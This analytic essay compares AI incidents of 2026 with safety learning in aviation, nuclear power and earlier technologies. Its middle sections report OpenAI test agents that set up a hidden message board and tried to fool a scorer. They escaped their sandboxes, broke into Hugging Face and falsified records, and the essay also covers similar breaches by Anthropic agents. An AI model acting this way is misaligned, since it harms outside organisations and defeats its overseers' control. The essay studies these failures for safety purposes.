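The last step made boilers and airliners safer without ending competition. An airline can't undercut its rivals by leaving out the ground warning device, because no airline may fly without it.

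It is harder to show how much of the improvement came from investigations. IATA found that states completed 63 per cent of the reports that an international treaty requires for accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had the lowest share, 19 per cent, and its airlines have about seven times the world's average accident rate. But in other regions, completing more reports does not consistently go with having fewer accidents. The former Soviet states in IATA's figures completed the most reports, 81 per cent, but have more accidents than average, while North Asia completed 67 per cent and has the fewest. One reason may be that countries learn from each other's investigations. An airline in Shanghai flies the same types of aircraft as one in Chicago and benefits from rules introduced after crashes in other countries.

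A society can learn this way only from failures that it survives, that it can see, and that happen often enough to study. A fault that brings down one flight in 10 million will cause about four crashes a year worldwide. But if a fault in a nuclear reactor causes an accident once in 10,000 years of operation, a fleet of 400 reactors will have such an accident only about once in 25 years. The technology must also change slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so a rule that takes two years to write still protects most of the people who will ever fly on it.

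### Nuclear power and the limits of averages

Judging by the rate and median cost of its accidents, the nuclear industry learned a great deal. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) measured the cost of nuclear accidents in dollars, including a sum for each death. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, and then settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. The median cost fell after Three Mile Island to less than a third of its earlier level.

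But the largest accidents became larger. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a summary by the same researchers, attributes 84 per cent of the total cost of 216 events to Chernobyl and Fukushima. In their model, an accident that costs over $20 million has a (20/x)^α chance of costing more than x million dollars, where α is between 0.5 and 0.6. If α is 0.55, about one such accident in 13 costs over $2 billion, and one in 140 costs more than the $166 billion they estimate for Fukushima. Because α is below 1, the average cost in the model is infinite. The average cost of past accidents is therefore a poor guide to future costs, because one huge accident can multiply it.

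Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Their 2015 preprint had given a figure of 50 years, which shows how much such forecasts can change. The forecasts are based on very few extreme events and leave out any improvements since Fukushima. Better reporting of small accidents may also explain part of the fall in the median. Wheatley and colleagues did not compare nuclear power with coal, whose smoke kills far more people.

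The finding does show that a safety record can improve for decades without revealing much about the worst case. Engineers try to assess the worst case by listing possible failures and estimating how likely each one is. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared such estimates with 99 actual events and found that the estimates understated the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

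### People as the last safeguard

When designers cannot rule out a failure, they often put a person in charge of watching for it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this works badly. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator has to watch a machine that almost never fails, but people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. Skills also fade without practice, yet the operator must take over when conditions are abnormal and call for unusual skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

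The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, is an example of a weak human safeguard. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, and at least three died of them. The machine could fire a weak electron beam directly at the patient, or a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within eight seconds. The software did not register the correction and fired the strong beam without the target in place.

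The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Minor faults were routine, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 on some days. The operator pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient trying to get up because the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

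Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, whose 1993 investigation is the standard account, found that the older Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. On the Therac-20 the fault only blew fuses, because that machine had a mechanical and electrical safeguard that the manufacturer left out of the newer one.

The learning loop also failed at its first step, because the manufacturer had told hospitals after earlier overdoses that the machine could not have caused them, and hospitals did not know about one another's accidents. After a second overdose in Tyler, the hospital's physicist and the operator uncovered the fault by practising typing until they could reproduce it. Congress did not require hospitals to report deaths from medical devices until 1990.

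An engineer who approves an AI agent's actions has the same problem as the operator. If the engineer checks 100 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful action will come up about once every 100 working days. If the agent were ten times more reliable, one would come up about once every 1,000 working days, and it would be even harder for the engineer to stay alert.

### AI as a normal technology

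The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people can manage AI as they managed earlier technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean harmless or minor.

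They restated the argument that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A new AI capability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time, and a more capable model can't remove most of the obstacles because they lie outside the model. For example, nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. They think harm arises when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene. They also think people can control AI systems from outside without first giving them the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

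AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that adoption will be slow and that AI can be controlled without being aligned. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people. It asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would be much like 2025.

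In 2026, that forecast looked accurate for the economy. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admired the essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong, noted that employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. AI use in American firms was growing but still limited to a minority. These facts don't show which side is right, however, because *AI 2027* also predicts that the largest changes will come after 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the changes they predict to take decades.

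One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two sharper predictions is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution gave people no special talent for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools, including AI. This view is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test unless someone specifies which tools the people may use.

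The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests, so the prediction may still be correct as worded, but the results weaken the reason for believing it.

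The claim that harm comes from deployment held up less well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the agents as a product, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could count any test with access to tools as deployment, but then the developer alone would control the first dangerous deployment, before the slower institutions they rely on had a chance to act.

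In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption does not stop criminals, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their remedy is resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands. The essay responds to Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified stopping companies from selling some products. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not to blame, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

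Kapoor and Narayanan are right that such measures need strong justification. But aviation already has a rule with two of those features. A manufacturer must satisfy the regulator that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, even if none of the manufacturer's aircraft has crashed. Treating AI like a normal dangerous technology could therefore include licensing, which is stricter than most rules governments have imposed on AI developers. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so their alternative depends on governments becoming more willing to do so.

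### Whether AI developers can learn the same way

Everyday failures may be easier to reduce in AI than they were in aviation. People survive many AI failures, such as those in *Agents of Chaos*. Developers can also correct a model they still run for all its users at once, whereas an airline has to modify its aircraft one by one.

Improvement also depends on who hears about failures. In a paper described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others ask developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Such tests can reveal a weakness before it causes an accident, but outsiders still need reports of what happens when agents are in use.

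The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, also included incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, but legislators dropped those words, so a near miss like the United crew's would probably not count.

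The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act's reporting duty broadly. It cites two other incidents that came to light later: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and one in June involving a breach of an Australian government health portal. Illinois's reporting duty does not begin until 2027.

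Independent investigation of AI is weaker still. METR saw Anthropic's internal data by invitation, whereas American air accident investigators don't need to be invited. The European Commission can demand information, which brings it closer to those investigators, but it also enforces the rules, so it would be judging its own work if poor regulation had contributed to an accident. The American air safety board is separate from the aviation regulator, the FAA, and can criticise it.

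Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. Air accident investigations routinely take more than a year, according to IATA, and by then an AI developer would probably have replaced the model that failed. Lessons about how to deploy and test models, such as which permissions to give an agent or how to isolate a test, should stay useful for longer, as should lessons about training methods that developers keep using. Investigators of AI accidents would do well to look for these lessons first.

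None of this helps with a first failure that is too large to recover from. A developer would have to prevent such a failure by acting on a prediction, as governments did with the Montreal Protocol, or on smaller, similar failures, which high-reliability organisations routinely study. Reports of near misses therefore matter most for the worst dangers, but the EU's definition excludes most near misses.

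## What the AI incidents of 2026 share with earlier disasters, and what is new

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of the proposed causes than most AI failures because three parties published accounts of it: the company whose agents carried it out, Hugging Face itself, and a team of outside investigators. The accounts agree on the main events but differ in how much weight they give to the agents' motives.

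### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into software to decide what safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string of characters called a flag. The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its products.

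The problem began in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It asked for the file in a note left on a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

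People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | After an alert, responders traced the scan to the run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
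| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face users' access keys on the public internet and broke into the company's servers | Hugging Face detected the intruder and locked it out |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own network | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents with the attack |

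Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents that involved more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer and asked whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The models had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken access keys and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

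Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the second message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

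According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them instead hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool an automatic scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators had little time to check its work. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat, but the attack could not have improved their scores because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the flag.

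The investigation had serious limits. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the early warnings and OpenAI's handling of them. Many transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the two models involved. The investigators caught errors in its work and could not rule out deliberate deception.

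OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the internal model and closely related models, and locked away their weights. It then paused some other training. It now requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff might have paused the run they allowed to continue on 27 June.

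### Which causes the record supports

Of the proposed causes, pursuing a measure instead of the goal it stands for has the clearest support. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at finding weaknesses, but the agents pursued the score. Training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a hidden program, earned a high reward by breaking into the place where the original was stored and copying it. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

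The task data also help to show whether harm is lower where a cause is weak. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could earn the reward honestly seldom needed the board. Unsolved tasks also kept agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that longer work made them more likely to join the board, so the figure does not separate the effect of lacking an honest way to earn the reward from the effect of working longer.

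Organisational failure is nearly as clear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs or failed to act on them. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the server failure on 5 July did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They fixed a security flaw and restarted the tests. This resembles Turner's incubation period. It is weaker evidence of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, because OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June, or say whether staff had come to see such escapes as ordinary or how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

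OpenAI also discovered part of the danger late, when it searched the records after the attack and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during training. But according to Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, it was an open secret among developers that they had long expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent it. Lock-in played no visible part, because only a few researchers used the internal model and OpenAI could shut it down within days.

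External cost may have played a role. OpenAI chose to test its models with fewer safeguards and stood to gain from the results, while Hugging Face had no say and had to rebuild its servers. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's network, so OpenAI had its own reasons to contain them. Nothing in the published accounts shows that anyone accepted the risk because outsiders would bear it.

The first-hand accounts contain no evidence about the role of competition. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argues that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own. That could explain why OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. But a company with no rivals might have resumed just as soon, and examining management was not part of the outside investigators' job.

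The accounts also contain nothing on whether OpenAI's own purposes had shifted. Something like Winner's reverse adaptation did happen among the agents. Some stopped working on their tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." However, Winner was describing how organisations change over decades, and this change took a few days in a test.

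The agents that carried out the attack belonged to one of the world's largest AI companies, so the spread of destructive power did not cause it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable. Yet wide access to AI helped the defenders in July. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

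### A normal accident and the Morris worm

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the attack. Several conditions did combine. Some tasks were impossible, the sandboxes shared a server with unknown flaws, OpenAI had trained the model to persist and to collaborate, and nobody was monitoring its chain of thought. Changing any one of these might have prevented the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI used lessons from the attack to improve its monitors.

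The system was much less tightly coupled than a reactor. Two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the break-in on 11 July, and OpenAI could have ended the test at any point. Events moved too fast for people to keep up on only one day, Saturday 11 July. An agent found a way to extract data early that morning, hundreds of others joined within hours, and by the afternoon one agent was running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

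Perrow would probably have grouped this accident with Challenger, as the result of large, avoidable mistakes. The Foundation uses the term more loosely, for failures that complex technology makes inevitable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow put airliners and chemical plants among the systems that people should tolerate and improve, so the Foundation is wrong to say he did not consider that a society might accept such accidents instead of redesigning or abandoning the technology.

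The Foundation mainly compares the 2026 incidents to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988 to measure the size of the network. It copied itself far more often than he expected and within hours had disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. System administrators, many of them strangers to one another, improvised a defence by telephone and bulletin board. The episode led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. The Foundation sees the worm as an accident that did limited harm and prepared institutions for deliberate attacks, although building a worldwide network of response teams took until about 2005.

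The two cases are alike in that nobody meant to do damage, the harm was limited, and others could already have exploited the weaknesses. OpenAI admitted its role five days after Hugging Face's announcement, not weeks later at a conference, as the Foundation claims. The disclosure was therefore better than the Foundation suggests, though it was still voluntary.

But the worm's behaviour was far easier to explain. Morris had written its methods of attack himself, and his worst mistake was setting one number too high. He feared that administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report that they already had the worm, so he made it install another copy one time in seven even when a machine reported having it. A much smaller fraction would have reduced the damage. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on computer security, contrasts programs that follow a script with AI agents that find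 their own way to a goal. OpenAI had not written an instruction to attack Hugging Face, so it had none to correct.

Researchers took the worm apart in a few days and could read what each piece did. Wijk and colleagues studied the AI incident with about $400,000 worth of AI analysis and still expected their account to contain errors. The Foundation says such accidents are a gift when people can understand them. People understood this one well enough to improve their defences, but not well enough to be sure why the agents behaved as they did.

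### Other tests that reached real targets

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, attacked real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) grouped the Hugging Face attack with two other incidents from the same weeks. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) during a test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

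A misconfigured test explains how an agent could reach a real target, but not why it attacked one. Misconfiguration is also a poor explanation of how OpenAI's agents reached their target, because the company had checked its sandbox and the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. A careless outside contractor cannot explain OpenAI's case either, because the company ran the test on its own network.

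OpenAI's report describes models going too far in ordinary work, much as they did in these tests, which asked them to attack something. On 8 May, an agent could not open the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break through the package server to get them. This suggests that blocked tasks and a habit of persistence mattered more than whether the task involved an attack.

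Another possibility is that test methods stayed the same while the models grew stronger. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" but that the models' capability had changed. That would resemble the scaled-up navy reactors in Perrow's account.

A simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute gives some support to Saxe. The institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its safety filters for hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. No real system was at risk. These rates depend on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds, so a more capable model could have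 a higher rate without attempting more attacks.

### What the earlier causes leave out

Most earlier machines caused harm by doing something a person had designed them to do or because a part broke. OpenAI's agents chose their own targets and methods and divided up the work. Their closest precedents are groups of people, such as the Wells Fargo staff who found their own ways to meet sales quotas. Over about four days, the agents developed personal mailboxes, rules for claiming shared equipment, and vetoes. These arrangements did not always work. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none replied.

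Some commentators object to how people describe this behaviour. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* criticises talk of agent "civilizations" and prefers the dry style of an air accident report. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* rejects the word "rogue". They have a point, since a model trained on human writing will produce phrases such as "our peers" whatever is going on inside it, but the behaviour still needs explaining however it is described.

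Some agents ended their runs early or risked breaking their equipment to give the others information about the scorer, which meant giving up their own chance of a good score. One wrote, "We should obey collective." An agent that pursued only its own score would not do this. OpenAI thinks its models learned to cooperate when it trained them to work together through an official tool, and then cooperated in settings where it had not provided the tool. If so, the harm came partly from combining two traits that OpenAI wanted, persistence and cooperation. Engineers can use Leveson's method to look for combinations like this, but to find this one they would have to know that the cooperation would spread to new settings.

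A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". Some that took part still ruled out certain actions. The agent that had found the access keys, for example, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset through a computer the agents had taken over. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them raised an alarm. One noted that it had no way to report outside the system. Developers could give agents a way to do so, though it would help only if agents used it.

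AI agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes tests a poor guide to ordinary use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and clean their exhaust only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers had noticed the high emissions by testing cars outside the laboratory. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

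Needham and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though less well than people. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, some kinds of misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect how a model behaves.

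In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had identified their task as a test, and studying how it was scored made them behave worse. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could cut its tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A test that makes a model look worse than it is in use is normally safer than one that makes it look better, unless the test itself can hurt people outside the laboratory.

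### Yudkowsky and Soares on failures nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that lessons from earlier machines will not be enough for superintelligent AI. They use three older fields to explain why. Engineers can't reach a space probe to repair it after launch. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can respond. A secure computer has to withstand attackers who search for any case its designers missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent AI would present all three difficulties at once, and that its developers would understand it less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors.

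They argue that training shapes a model's behaviour without letting developers choose its goals precisely, so a very capable model will probably have goals its developers did not intend. Such a model would have reason to stop people from changing it or switching it off, and to behave well until it was able to stop them. Developers would therefore have to perfect their methods on models too weak to defeat people. The methods would then have to work the first time on a model strong enough to do so, because nobody would be left to investigate a failure.

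This last step is the strongest part of the argument because the way aviation became safer has a real limit. It worked because other people survived each crash and could study it, and because inspectors did not have to deal with aircraft that concealed their defects. The argument is weaker on timing. If models become dangerous gradually, some will fail in serious but survivable ways, and developers might learn enough from those failures to prevent worse ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that lessons from weaker models will not carry over to stronger ones, but nobody has been able to test this.

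The Hugging Face attack supports part of their case. OpenAI did not want the behaviour that its training had encouraged, and agents carried on after writing that the attack was outside their task. The evidence on resistance to correction is mixed. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they tried this out in small, obvious ways. They were almost always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people. Most of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the investigators describe no attempt by the agents to prevent this.

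Writing on her own behalf in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It was certainly a warning, but we can only guess whether more will follow.

Haldar considers the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. OpenAI already had monitors, and instructions for its products that discouraged such behaviour, but it used neither in these tests. Someone could also have stopped the run in June. The systems explanation is therefore the better one for this incident, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI from outside without first perfecting its aims.

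The evidence is less reassuring about stronger models. OpenAI tested its own safeguards, and did so afterwards, in preliminary experiments. Even if a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single attacker found the first access keys.

### How much of AI research AI now does

The argument over timing also depends on whether people or AI systems do the research. If AI speeds up the development of its successors, people have less time to learn from each model before a stronger one arrives.

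Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, more than half still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

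An independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), had less favourable results. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that AI can do much of the work of research before it can be trusted to make the judgements involved.

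Safety work has the same weakness. METR and Redwood could not have read the Hugging Face records in six days without AI, and the AI they used had helped to produce those records. If a future model were less honest, investigators who depended on it might not find out.

### Evidence that could settle it

The case for continuity with earlier technologies would weaken if an agent escaped with all of a product's safeguards running, hid its actions from people and not only from a scorer, or worked to prevent its own shutdown. It would also weaken if unauthorised attacks rose steadily from one model to the next despite better controls. The British simulation offers slight evidence of such a rise, but it compares only two models.

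It is harder to say what should reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect a dangerous model to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour alone can't count for much. It would be stronger evidence that lessons carry over from weaker models to stronger ones if developers could examine a model and correctly predict, several times in a row, how its stronger successor would behave in situations new to both. Reliable methods for reading a model's aims from its internal workings would help for the same reason.

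The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations into whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would remove it. OpenAI could run an experiment that would be informative for both sides. It would train two versions of a similar model, one without rewards for cheating and one without training in collaboration, and give both the same impossible tasks in a properly isolated network. If the attacks stopped, an ordinary engineering failure would explain most of what happened. If they continued, or stopped only when the model had reason to think someone was watching, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case. Outsiders can't run the experiment, because OpenAI has locked away the original model and controls its training records.
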